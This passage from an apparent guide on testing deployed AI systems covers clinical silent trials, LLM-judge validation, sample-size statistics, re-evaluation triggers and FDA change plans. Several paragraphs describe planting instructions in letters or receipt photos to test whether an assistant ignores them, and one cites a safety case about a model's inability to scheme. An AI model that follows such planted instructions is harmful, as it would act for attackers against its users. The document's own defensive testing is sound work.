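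The team first checks the live data feed, since a laboratory result may arrive in different units from those in the research data, or hours after the model needs it. Once the feed works, the team fixes the model version and runs it for every eligible patient at the moment when staff would use the prediction. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes such a test at Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London. The model, which predicts how long heart patients will stay, ran on 1,052 admissions over six months in 2024. The system stored each prediction out of clinicians' sight. Seeing it might have led them to change their plans, and so changed the outcomes. The researchers later compared the predictions with the actual stays, month by month.

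If the model misses its targets, the team looks for the cause. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts obstructive hydronephrosis, kidney swelling caused by a blockage, in infants. Its AUROC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50, no better than chance, in the silent trial. The researchers found changes in the patients' ages, the image format, and the ratio of left to right kidneys among the obstructed cases. After they corrected for these differences, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two independent silent-trial datasets. Testing on new data mattered because a team that repairs a model using one group of patients cannot use the same group to prove that the repair works.

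The team can then put the model into use, extend the trial, repair the model and repeat the trial, or abandon the model. Even a good result does not show whether staff will act on the predictions or whether patients will benefit. *AI as an intervention* recommends silent trials to measure how a model behaves under local conditions and randomised trials to measure its effect on patients. For models that raise an alert only above a certain risk score, *DEPLOYR* suggests a cheaper design that compares patients just above the cut-off with those just below it, who should be similar apart from the alert. Randomised trials and cut-off comparisons both require the model to be in use, so the team might reasonably go live in one ward first, for a limited period.

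### Singapore's Starter Kit and testing the whole application

Generative systems need tests of more than a single prediction. The most detailed public method for organisations building on language models is probably Singapore's Starter Kit, which is voluntary. The consultation draft of 2025 covered four risks. The current version, 1.0, dates from January 2026 and adds bias in decision making, making five:

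- hallucination and inaccuracy, including omissions;
- bias in decision making, meaning recommendations that are systematically unfair to some groups;
- undesirable content, such as hateful or illegal text;
- data leakage;
- vulnerability to adversarial prompts, which are inputs written to override the application's safeguards.

Testers first choose the relevant risks and set thresholds, then test the application and analyse the results. Some thresholds allow no failures in the test set, for example on content about self-harm. Others are based on human performance, a previous version or a similar product. IMDA also asks testers to read the failures even when the application passes, because an application that is 99% accurate may be dangerously wrong in the other 1% of cases.

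IMDA allows a team to relax a threshold after seeing the results if it documents good reasons, such as a new safeguard. But a team that wants to launch can usually find a reason, so someone outside the team should approve the change.

Choosing which risks to test also needs care. In IMDA's example of a medical chatbot, leakage and adversarial prompts could matter less because only staff use it. The discharge tool is also internal, but it reads letters from outside, and anyone who can get a letter into the record can include instructions to the tool. IMDA mentions uploaded files and emails as routes for such attacks, and recommends simple tests even for risks that seem minor.

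In the second step, testers start with the application's final output. They split a long answer into separate statements and compare each one with a reference. If a draft summary makes 20 statements and 19 are correct, its precision is 95%. If the reference contains 25 facts and the draft includes only 19 of them, its completeness is 76%. The hospital needs both figures because omissions lower only completeness.

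Next, testers examine the components. An allergy may be missing because the tool never retrieved the scanned letter, which calls for a better search, or because it retrieved the letter but left the allergy out, which calls for changes to the prompt or model. Testers can tell which happened by comparing the retrieved documents with a list of those the tool should have found. The comparison is worth making even when the output is correct, since the tool may have retrieved the wrong documents and guessed. KnowOrNot, a tool from Singapore's Government Technology Agency, checks for guessing by removing pieces of information one at a time and seeing whether the model still answers.

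Safeguards need their own tests. Testers give a filter both harmful and harmless inputs, then count the harmful ones it misses and the harmless ones it blocks. If the filter produces scores, they also check the score of each missed attack. Lowering the cut-off might catch an attack that scored just under it, but would also cause more false alarms. An attack that scored near zero needs a better filter. To test for attacks through documents, testers can plant an instruction in a letter, like the notes planted for the refund assistant, and check that the tool ignores it. Running the same cases with a safeguard switched off shows how much it contributes. IMDA advises rerunning the full test set after any change to the system's standing instructions, because a fix for one failure can cause another.

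Version 1.0 leaves applications that act through tools to future work, so the online shop needs additional tests for its refund assistant. It can test the assistant on a copy of its order database, restore the copy to the same state before each run, and score the payments as well as the replies. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft four-stage method for designing an organisation's own assessments, covers agents as well as predictive and language models.

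### Scoring by experts and by a second model

Ordinary software can score some outputs, for example by checking whether the word "penicillin" appears under "Allergies". It gives the same score every time, but may reject a correct answer that is worded unexpectedly. Experts can recognise such answers, but they are slow and sometimes disagree. Many teams therefore use a second language model as a judge, giving it the output, a reference answer and written criteria. According to IMDA, such judges can be inconsistent between runs, favour longer answers and share the weaknesses they are supposed to detect.

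A team has to check the judge against people before relying on its scores. *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether language models uphold the norms of research integrity, shows how to do this. The researchers took 1,000 responses, 200 for each of five ways of phrasing the requests. Three people labelled every response by the same rules as the judges, and the majority label became the reference. GPT-5.5 agreed with it on 90.8% of the cases it validly judged, and Claude Opus 4.7 on 91.5%. Pairs of people agreed with each other on 90.5% to 93.2%, so the judges did about as well as a person. (The comparison slightly flatters the judges, because a majority vote removes some individual mistakes.)

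Across the whole experiment, the two judges agreed with each other 96.3% of the time, more often than either agreed with the people. This suggests that the judges make some of the same errors, and that a second judge cannot replace the human check.

High agreement can also be meaningless when failures are rare. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a judge and the researchers agreed on 102 of 105 labels for whether a response contained a faithful description. The judge had simply marked every response as faithful, and missed all three that the researchers considered inaccurate. Cohen's kappa exposes this by correcting for chance:

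κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which is how often the judge and the researchers would agree if each kept their overall proportions of labels but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. A judge that always answers "faithful" would agree with these researchers on 102 of 105 labels, but chance agreement would be just as high, so its kappa is zero. The hospital has the same problem, because if 2% of drafts omit an allergy, a judge that approves every draft is right 98% of the time. The hospital should plant omissions in some drafts and report the share that the judge catches.

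Agreement between LLM judges and humans also depends on the question. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three judges on replies to users with signs of psychosis. Their overall kappas against human consensus were 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56, but kappas on individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 achieved 0.78 when checking ordinary medical concepts but only 0.24 when checking concepts that researchers had altered. A judge therefore needs checking on each criterion, with local cases, and again whenever its version changes.

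Agreement between experts is a sensible yardstick for a judge's kappa, since no single threshold suits every task. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a judge reached 0.77 on one criterion, where pairs of experts ranged from 0.62 to 0.88. If experts barely agree, the team should first clarify the criteria. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026), two experts who reviewed a judge's work largely agreed on whether its scores were valid (0.79) but hardly at all on the quality of its explanations (0.12).

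How a team runs the check can inflate the result. The shipping experts assessed verdicts the judge had already given, and people who see a verdict first may be inclined to accept it. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* reports kappas of 0.84 to 0.92, but counts ambiguous cases as agreement with the judge. Some teams skip the check. Of 49 healthcare studies in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), 13 used no human evaluators to validate the judge, and 21 used one to four.

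The hospital's pharmacists should score their sample before they see the judge's verdicts, and mark unclear cases as unclear. The hospital should keep their labels with the raw outputs, because it can use the labels to correct the reported omission rate for the judge's mistakes.

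## How many test cases are needed and how to compare runs

Suppose the hospital runs its discharge tool on 300 past records and no draft omits an allergy. The tool's true omission rate may still be above zero, because a different 300 records might have included a failure. The hospital can calculate how high the rate could be before finding no omissions in 300 records becomes implausible.

### What a clean run shows

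If the tool fails on a share *p* of cases, each case has a probability of 1 − *p* of passing. If the cases are also independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the others, the probability that all *n* pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, testers look for the failure rate at which this falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate, and statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three. So 300 cases without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is under 1%, while a claim of under 0.1% requires about 3,000. Srivastava gives the exact counts as 299 and 2,995.

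IMDA suggests at least 30–50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100–200 for a wider one. By the rule, a run of 50 prompts with no failures is still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 6%, and a run of 200 with a rate of 1.5%. Tests of this size can find common faults, but they cannot rule out rare ones. Detecting a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000 prompts by the formula, not the roughly 10,000 that IMDA states. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing even one failure is only 63%.

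For rare failures, a clean run may barely change what a tester should believe. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a model that produces harmful output either 0.1% or 0.05% of the time. A tester who starts out thinking the two rates equally likely should still give the higher one a probability of about 44% after 520 clean prompts. Kaur suggests using tests that better distinguish safe systems from unsafe ones, instead of more prompts. If an attack succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe system and 10% against a safe one, a single failed attack provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts. These success rates are illustrative, and testers seldom know the real ones. Still, the principle supports the hospital's plan to try to make the tool drop an allergy from the dedicated field, which is quicker than waiting for it to happen.

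### When some cases fail

The hospital's limit for allergies in notes and letters is 2%, so a tool can fail on some records and still meet it. If no records fail, about 150 are enough to support the claim that the tool meets the limit. With one failure it takes about 240, with two about 310, and with five about 520. A tool that fails on 5 of 500 records therefore has slightly too few records to support the claim, even though its observed failure rate is 1%, half the limit.

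Srivastava would mark that claim "unresolved" because the upper limit is above the threshold, and warns against treating unresolved claims as safe. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for retesting AI agents, also allows three verdicts. A system passes if the whole confidence interval (the range of rates reasonably compatible with the results) meets the threshold, and fails if none of it does. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

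An inconclusive result is often predictable. If the tool's true omission rate is 1%, a test on 500 records has a 44% chance of supporting the conclusion that the rate is within the 2% limit. With 1,000 records, the chance rises to about 79%. This probability of reaching the right conclusion is called power. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends using it, where possible, to choose the number of cases.

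### Comparing two versions

When the supplier releases an update, the hospital wants to know whether the new version omits more allergies than the old one. Suppose it tests each version on a separate random sample of records. The number of records needed per version is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power. To detect a rise from 2% to 4%, the hospital needs 7.85 × 0.058 / 0.0004, or about 1,140 records per version. With only 300 per version, it would miss this doubling about 70% of the time. Smaller changes are much more expensive, and a rise from 2% to 3% takes about 3,800 records per version.

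### Running both versions on the same cases

The hospital can usually manage with fewer records if it tests both versions on the same ones. Some records are hard for any version, so with separate samples, one version may do worse merely because it got more of the hard ones.

Only the records on which the versions disagree help to show which is better. McNemar's test, the standard method, assumes that if the versions are equally good, each is equally likely to be the wrong one on any of these records. Suppose they disagree on 16 records, and the new version is wrong on 13 of them. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would happen about 2% of the time (this probability is the p-value). The hospital therefore has good evidence that the update made the tool worse, regardless of how many records both versions handled correctly.

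The saving depends on how far the two versions fail on the same records. For a rise from 2% to 4%, with 80% power:

| Overlap between failures | Records on which the versions disagree | Records needed, each run through both versions |
|---|---|---|
| No more than chance | 5.8% | About 1,140 |
| New version repeats half the old failures | 4% | About 780 |
| New version repeats all the old failures | 2% | About 385 |

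Even in the first row, the hospital saves work, since separate samples would require pharmacists to label 2,280 records.

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, measured how much pairing reduces the number of questions needed, using 40 pairs of language models from a public leaderboard. The paired method typically needed fewer than half as many questions as a standard formula for separate samples (the median ratio was 2.15). Even so, 11 of the 40 comparisons had too few questions to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power. Kotawala also found that with three of five common formulas and tools for planning such tests, a user who applied the usual adjustment for pairing would get 515 cases when the correct answer was 1,028.

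### Showing that an update is no worse

A test that finds no significant difference does not show that two versions are equally good. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) compared two ways of choosing video frames for a model to examine. The methods disagreed on 35 of 200 questions, with 18 favouring one method and 17 the other. A test with that many disagreements has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least 8.3 percentage points, so a hospital relying on a similar result could easily approve a worse version.

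A non-inferiority test avoids the problem by requiring evidence that the update is not unacceptably worse. Before testing, the hospital sets a margin, the largest increase in failures it would accept. It then calculates a confidence interval for the increase and accepts the update only if the upper end is below the margin. If there are too few cases, the interval is wide and the update fails, so running a small test doesn't make an update easier to approve.

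*Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) used this method to check whether compressing a coding model made it worse. The margin was 3 percentage points, or about 16 of the 542 tasks. After a correction for testing several model sizes, the compressed version clearly passed at one size and narrowly missed at two others, with p-values of 0.051 against a limit of 0.05.

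The choice of margin largely determines how many test cases are needed. Suppose the old and new discharge tools both omit 2% of allergies and disagree on 2% of records. With 80% power and a 5% chance of accepting an update whose true omission rate is worse by exactly the margin, the hospital needs about 310 records for a margin of 2 points, 1,240 for 1 point and 4,950 for half a point. Halving the margin quadruples the number of cases. But a margin of 2 points would let the omission rate almost double, so the 310-record test is hardly worth running.

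Losses within the margin can also add up. If each update only has to come within 1 point of its predecessor, five updates could make the tool nearly 5 points worse without any of them failing. The hospital should therefore keep checking each version against the original 2% limit.

### Testing every month

Suppose the hospital repeats its comparison every month on fresh records, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is then 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Staff who have investigated a few false alarms may be slow to act on a real one.

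The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% among the monthly tests, so each has a 0.42% chance of raising a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm over the year is then just under 5%. The correction requires more cases: with separate samples, detecting a rise from 2% to 4% takes about 2,000 records per version instead of 1,140.

Holm's method is less strict and suits several claims tested at once. With three claims, the smallest p-value must be below 1.7%, the next below 2.5% and the last below 5%, and the tester stops at the first one that isn't below its limit. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) combined this method with McNemar's test to compare its best model with several others on 1,664 questions about patients. Holm's method is awkward for monthly tests because the tester needs all the p-values before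 ranking them.

Staff who want to check results as they accumulate can use an "anytime-valid" test, which controls the false-alarm rate however often they look. In Kotawala's analysis, this roughly doubled the threshold a difference had to exceed.

A hospital without a statistician could repeat any failed test on new records before acting. The chance of two false alarms in a row is 0.25% in any month, or about 3% over a year. But both tests must also detect a real deterioration, which happens only 64% of the time if each has 80% power. For a hazard as serious as an omitted allergy, the hospital should probably restrict the tool while it runs the second test.

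Repeated testing can also produce false passes. If a faulty tool has a 5% chance of passing each test, and its supplier can run twelve tests on fresh cases and report the best result, the tool has a 46% chance of passing at least once. A buyer should therefore ask the supplier how many tests it ran as well as what the result was.

### Different answers from identical runs

Even at a temperature of zero, a language model may include an allergy in one draft of a record and omit it from the next. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) traces this partly to rounding. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the total can depend slightly on the order of addition, which changes with how the provider batches requests. A tiny difference in the total may lead the model to choose a different word.

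Testers who run each case several times must decide how to combine the results. The average failure rate suits the discharge tool, because each patient normally gets one draft. For safety rules, *Agentic Behavior Engineering* proposes a stricter measure called pass^k, in which a case passes only if all *k* runs succeed. A model that succeeds on a case 95% of the time has a 77% chance of succeeding five times in a row. The proposal requires every safety case to pass and suggests a pass rate such as 95% for ordinary cases. The rule of three applies here too, so a model that passes every run may still fail occasionally.

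Repeats of one case are not new cases. If the hospital generates ten drafts from each of 100 records, it has 1,000 drafts but only 100 patients. Suppose the tool always fails on the same two records. The other nine drafts of each record then add nothing, and the hospital knows no more than it would from 100 drafts. If failures instead strike entirely at random, the 1,000 drafts are worth 1,000 cases. Most systems are in between. The usual formula for the equivalent number of independent cases is

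*nk* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

where *n* is the number of records, *k* is the number of drafts per record, and *r* is the correlation between drafts of the same record. If *r* is 0.5, the 1,000 drafts are worth about 180 independent cases. When extra records are available, the hospital therefore learns more about future patients from adding them than from repeating the old ones.

NIST's *New Report*, which introduces the institute's 2026 guidance on evaluation statistics, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the particular questions in a test, while generalized accuracy is performance on the wider set of similar questions. Repeated runs are enough to estimate benchmark accuracy precisely, but an estimate of generalized accuracy also depends on which questions happened to be in the test, so its confidence interval is wider. NIST found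 that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A hospital choosing a tool for next year's patients needs to compare the options on generalized accuracy.

The statistical model NIST recommends also separates variation between questions from variation between runs of the same question. In one example, models averaged roughly 83% on both a set of word problems about tables and a set of logic problems, but they were less consistent between runs on the logic problems.

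Cases can be related without being exact repeats. *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?* (2026) ran 100 programming tasks under five conditions, which gave 500 pairs of runs for each model. Since pairs from the same task are not independent, the researchers also counted how many tasks improved or got worse. At the hospital, the same problem arises with several admissions of one patient, or many letters from one clinic. Ignoring these relationships can change the conclusion. On a benchmark of about 12,000 questions, Kotawala compared neighbouring models in the top ten and found too little data to separate four of the nine pairs. After allowing for similarities between questions on the same subject, the number of pairs that could not be separated rose to six.

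### Correcting for the scorer's mistakes

The calculations so far assume that every score is correct, but scorers make mistakes. When failures are rare, even a good scorer can badly distort the measured failure rate. Many testers face this problem. In the AI Verify Foundation's pilot, 14 testers used language models as judges.

Suppose 2% of drafts omit an allergy. The hospital's judge flags 90% of those drafts (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of the rest (its specificity). Among 1,000 drafts, 20 are faulty and the judge flags 18 of them. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 980 sound drafts, which is 49. The reported failure rate is therefore 67 in 1,000, or 6.7%, more than three times the true rate.

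Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that medical statisticians have used since 1978:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.017 / 0.85, which recovers the 2%. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, the reported rate is the true failures the judge catches plus the sound drafts it wrongly flags. Solving that equation for the true rate gives the correction.

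The hospital has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from drafts that its pharmacists have labelled, and errors in those estimates carry over into the corrected rate. If the pharmacists label 100 faulty and 100 sound drafts, the confidence interval around the corrected 2% runs from zero to about 7%, which is too wide to check a 2% limit. Most of the uncertainty comes from specificity, because an error of one percentage point there moves the corrected rate by more than a point. The correction also becomes unstable when the judge is poor, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out, because the denominator approaches zero.

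Sometimes the pharmacists' time is better used on the test itself. Lee, Zeng and colleagues compared seven judges with human-only scoring on a set of chatbot comparisons, using the same number of human labels for each method. Human-only scoring gave the more precise estimate every time, although a judge did better on an easier task.

For rare failures, combining the judge with pharmacist review would probably work well. The pharmacists read all 67 drafts the judge flagged and discard the 49 false alarms. That leaves 18 real omissions, and dividing by the judge's 90% sensitivity gives an estimated 20, or 2% of the 1,000 drafts. The hospital no longer needs to know the judge's specificity, but it still needs a good estimate of its sensitivity. Planted omissions can provide that estimate only if they are as hard to spot as real ones.

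The formula works even if the labelled drafts and the test have different failure rates, but the judge must make mistakes at the same rates in both. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 pairs of review comments to measure how accurately GPT-5.4 recognises similar ones, then corrected its judgments of 65,704 pairs on the assumption that its accuracy stayed constant. That assumption is riskier when the tool changes. If an update alters the layout of the drafts and the judge's specificity slips from 95% to 93%, the reported failure rate rises from 6.7% to 8.7%, even though the tool omits no more allergies than before. The pharmacists should therefore label some drafts from each new version.

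### Whether the cases represent future use

All these calculations assume that the test cases are a random sample of the cases the system will meet. Kaur lists this as a separate condition from having enough cases, and adding more cases of the wrong kind doesn't meet it. Three thousand clean records from the general medical wards are little evidence of how the system will perform in a cancer ward the hospital plans to add next year.

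If the hospital knows how its test differs from real use, it can adjust the result. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes how to divide existing cases into classes and weight each class by how often it should occur in use. Suppose the tool omits 1% of allergies recorded in typed notes and 5% of those recorded in scanned letters. If 80% of the test records have the allergy in a typed note and 20% have it in a scanned letter, the overall omission rate is 1.8%, which is within the limit. If scanned letters account for half of these allergies in real use, the weighted rate is 3% and the tool fails.

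Weighting makes the result less precise, because the scanned letters now count for half of it but make up only a fifth of the data. It also can't correct for a kind of record that is missing from the test. A confidence interval doesn't account for that gap either, since it covers only chance variation among the kinds of cases that the hospital sampled.

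## Deciding when checks must be rerun

A test result holds for the configured system and the deployment setting that produced it. When the online shop's developer releases a new model, or the shop starts selling in Spain, staff have to work out which old results they can still use. This is easier if they have agreed in advance on re-evaluation triggers, which are changes or signals that require them to rerun some or all of their checks.

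### Which changes touch which claims

The shop makes four main claims about its refund assistant, and different changes put different claims in doubt. The claims are that the assistant decides refunds correctly, that it ignores instructions planted in documents, that a check on the shop's server blocks refunds above the limit, and that clerks catch wrong refunds among those that need their approval.

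| Change | Example at the shop | Claims in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The developer replaces the model with its successor | Correct decisions; resistance to planted instructions |
| Prompt or tool change | Staff rewrite the refund instructions, or add a tool that changes delivery addresses | The same two; a new tool also needs claims of its own |
| Silent vendor update | The provider compresses the model without telling anyone | The same as for a new model version |
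| New site or user group | The shop opens in Spain | Every claim about a rate, because the mix of requests is different |
| Changed workflow | Each clerk now approves twice as many refunds | Clerks catch wrong refunds |
| New threat | Fraudsters learn to hide instructions in photographs of receipts | Resistance to planted instructions |

The server check still works after most of these changes because it works the same way whatever the model outputs. Staff need to retest it mainly when someone changes the check or gives the assistant another way to pay, such as store credit.

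Changes to workflow are easy to miss because nobody touches the software. The hospital's discharge tool made care worse if doctors corrected 30% of the omitted allergies instead of 50%, and longer shifts alone could cause that drop. New threats are even harder to spot because nothing at the shop changes. Srivastava points out that people who misuse a system respond to its safeguards, so a misuse test holds only for the version tested and the effort the testers put in.

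Improving a model can also invalidate safety evidence. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* makes this point about a safety argument based on what a model cannot do. Developers want some of the missing abilities because they make a model more useful, so ordinary progress may remove the basis for the argument. For example, if the shop's assistant is safe partly because it cannot fill in a payment form, that protection ends when a better model can.

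### Four kinds of rerun

Srivastava describes four occasions for going back to the evidence:

- By calendar: staff review the evidence when it, or the authorisation to use the system, reaches its expiry date.
- By event: a known change, an incident or a near miss leads staff to recheck whatever it affects.
- By monitoring alarm: a figure that staff track, such as complaints about refunds, crosses a limit they set beforehand.
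- By scheduled challenge: staff deliberately cause failures, for instance by attempting over-limit refunds, to see whether the safeguards and the monitoring still work.

Checks that are rerun only on a fixed schedule can leave faults undetected for a long time. A fault that appears at random between quarterly reviews goes unnoticed for about 45 days on average, and between annual reviews for about six months. Reruns triggered by events or alarms are quicker, but somebody has to report the event, and an alarm covers only what staff chose to measure. Even a quick alarm can come too late. In 2012 a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. An organization should therefore rerun checks before it releases changes of its own.

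Scheduled challenges also test controls that normal use may not. If no over-limit refund has gone out for six months, the server check may be working, or nobody may have tried to get past it. Only a deliberate attempt can show whether the check works.

How often checks are rerun should depend on what could go wrong. For failures with serious consequences and unproven safeguards, Srivastava suggests daily checks of the monitored signals, weekly review by a person, monthly retests of the safeguards, and an authorisation that lasts at most 90 days. At the other end of the scale, the signals need checking monthly and the safeguards yearly. These intervals are illustrative, and Srivastava did not derive them from data.

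### Full and partial reruns

A full rerun repeats every check, so staff can catch effects nobody predicted without knowing which parts of the system affect which others. For example, a new paragraph about returns might make the assistant more likely to follow planted instructions. But a full rerun takes longer than a partial one and, unless staff correct for the number of checks, produces more false alarms.

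In a partial rerun, staff repeat only the checks that the change could have affected. This saves work, but the reliability of the result depends on how well they understand the system.

The better choice depends largely on how much staff time each check takes. A computer can run several hundred stored prompts overnight, so the shop might as well repeat all its automated tests after every change. Partial reruns make more sense for checks that take up people's time, such as the hospital's trial of whether doctors notice planted omissions. The trial's results probably still hold if the supplier adjusts how the discharge tool searches old letters, because the drafts look the same to doctors. But the hospital should repeat the trial if the supplier moves the allergy list to the second page.

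### Cancelling only the evidence that a change affects

R-BED, which Srivastava published in November 2026, includes a procedure for partial reruns. Staff keep a register with a record for each piece of evidence. The record contains:

- the claim, and where to find the test and its results;
- the configuration at the time, including the model, prompts, tools, permissions, data sources and safeguards;
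- the date, the owner, a date for review and, optionally, a firm expiry date;
- the components on which the evidence depends, each rated critical, relevant or peripheral.

When a component changes, staff rate the change as a patch, minor or major, and look up the effect on each record that depends on it:

| Size of change | Critical dependency | Relevant dependency | Peripheral dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
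| Patch | Review | No effect | No effect |
| Minor | Retest | Review | No effect |
| Major | Invalid | Retest | Review |

"Review" means that a person confirms the evidence still holds. Evidence marked "retest" can support the existing authorisation until a stated deadline, but nobody may use it to justify giving the system more authority. Evidence marked "invalid" supports nothing, and the claim that relied on it becomes unresolved again. If an authorisation relies on evidence marked "retest" or "invalid", the person responsible for the authorisation must reconsider it. An authorisation can't last longer than the evidence it relies on.

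Srivastava applies the table to the invented refund assistant. By this stage the shop has added the server check on refund limits and a second check that restricts each customer to their own account. The shop has four records: forced attempts at over-limit refunds, a drill to test the monitoring, forced attempts to see another customer's data, and a drill to measure how quickly staff detect a failure.

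| Change | Over-limit refunds | Monitoring drill | Other customers' data | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch to the prompt | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Minor change to the account check | No effect | No effect | Retest | No effect |
| Minor model update | Retest | No effect | Review | No effect |
| Major model change | Invalid | Review | Retest | No effect |

Suppose the shop is running a 30-day pilot on 5% of customer requests, and the developer makes a major change to the model on day 12. The claim that the server blocks over-limit refunds becomes unresolved. To restore it, an independent reviewer repeats the forced attempts in a copy of the payment system. The pilot allows a failure rate of at most 10%. If none of 60 attempts results in a payment, the upper limit on the failure rate is 6%, which meets that threshold. When the team first tried this, it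 made only 25 attempts. None succeeded, but the upper limit was 13.7%, so the claim stayed unresolved. With ten attempts, the upper limit would be 31% even if none succeeded.

The reviewer also repeats the attempts to see other customers' data. Someone checks that the monitoring drill is still valid, but nobody needs to repeat the detection drill. Finally, the named person decides whether the pilot can continue. Although the procedure reduces testing, the shop still needs this decision after even a minor update, because the pilot's terms end the authorisation whenever the model, the tools or the server check changes version.

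The example also shows how much the decision to rerun a check depends on the ratings. The evidence about over-limit refunds is rated as critically dependent on the model. This seems overcautious, since the testers forced the attempts themselves and the server check does not depend on what the model writes, but it only adds an unnecessary afternoon of testing. More seriously, none of the four records covers whether the assistant decides ordinary refunds correctly, which a new model is most likely to change. The shop would need a fifth record, with the model as a critical dependency.

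Srivastava states that nobody has empirically validated the method. The register exists in software only as a demonstration script, and Srivastava has proposed seven studies of the framework but run none of them. The dependency ratings in the example are assumptions that Srivastava chose to reproduce an already published table. The example therefore shows that the rules produce a definite answer, but it can't show that the answer is right.

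### Change plans for medical devices

Medical device manufacturers in the United States can already agree on reruns with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before a change happens. Normally, they need new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is a burden for AI devices, which manufacturers may want to retrain often. A predetermined change control plan allows the FDA to authorise specified future changes when it authorises the device.

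The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan has three parts:

- a description of the planned modifications;
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them;
- an assessment of their impact.

Under the FDA's 2024 edition of the guidance, the description must specify what will change and how the modified device should perform. The protocol covers data handling, retraining, evaluation and release, and includes acceptance criteria that the manufacturer sets in advance. The impact assessment lists the benefits and risks of each modification and explains how the tests in the protocol will control the risks.

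When the manufacturer later wants to make a change, it checks that the plan covers the change and that it has followed the protocol. If so, it documents the change and releases it. If a retrained model misses the acceptance criteria, the manufacturer must keep the old model in place or, in most cases, apply for authorisation of the new one. Releasing the new model anyway would generally make the device illegal to sell. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* warns that a plan does not permit new intended uses or unrestricted replacement of the model.

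One manufacturer has used a plan to update Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to reach the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original device. Keeping the original targets avoids the slow decline that can occur when each version only has to match its predecessor. The manufacturer also had to show that the update was no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients. It kept each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets.

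Few manufacturers have such a plan. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, looked for them among 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 2023 and 2025. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 43 of the devices (5.4%) had one. Dabek and colleagues call this a possible missed opportunity and suspect unidentified barriers. Many manufacturers may also not intend to change their models, or may change them so rarely that a new application is less trouble than preparing a plan.

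The study also found that a list of modifications was public for 90% of the plans, a protocol for 83% and an impact assessment for 72%. For 74% there was a plan for notifying users, and of those, 70% relied at least partly on changes to the labelling or instructions. Only 30% included writing to users directly. A hospital could therefore miss an update if its staff don't read the revised instructions.

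Even a good plan covers only the manufacturer's changes, not the hospital's own, such as a new scanner or a different rota. The manufacturer's tests also may not include patients like the hospital's. A plan can also make results harder to share between hospitals. MedTech Dive notes that manufacturers should state whether they will make a change on every device or adapt it to each clinic. If they adapt it, two hospitals that bought the same product may end up with different models, and each will need its own evidence.

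Other regulators are taking up the idea. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has finalised a document on how to adopt it. The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that changes the provider defined in advance are exempt.

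### Dependencies that nobody declared

A partial rerun fails if the list of dependencies is incomplete. Suppose the refund assistant uses a separate search model to find the returns policy, and nobody put that model in the register. The provider updates the model and the assistant starts retrieving last year's policy, but every record in the register still appears unaffected.

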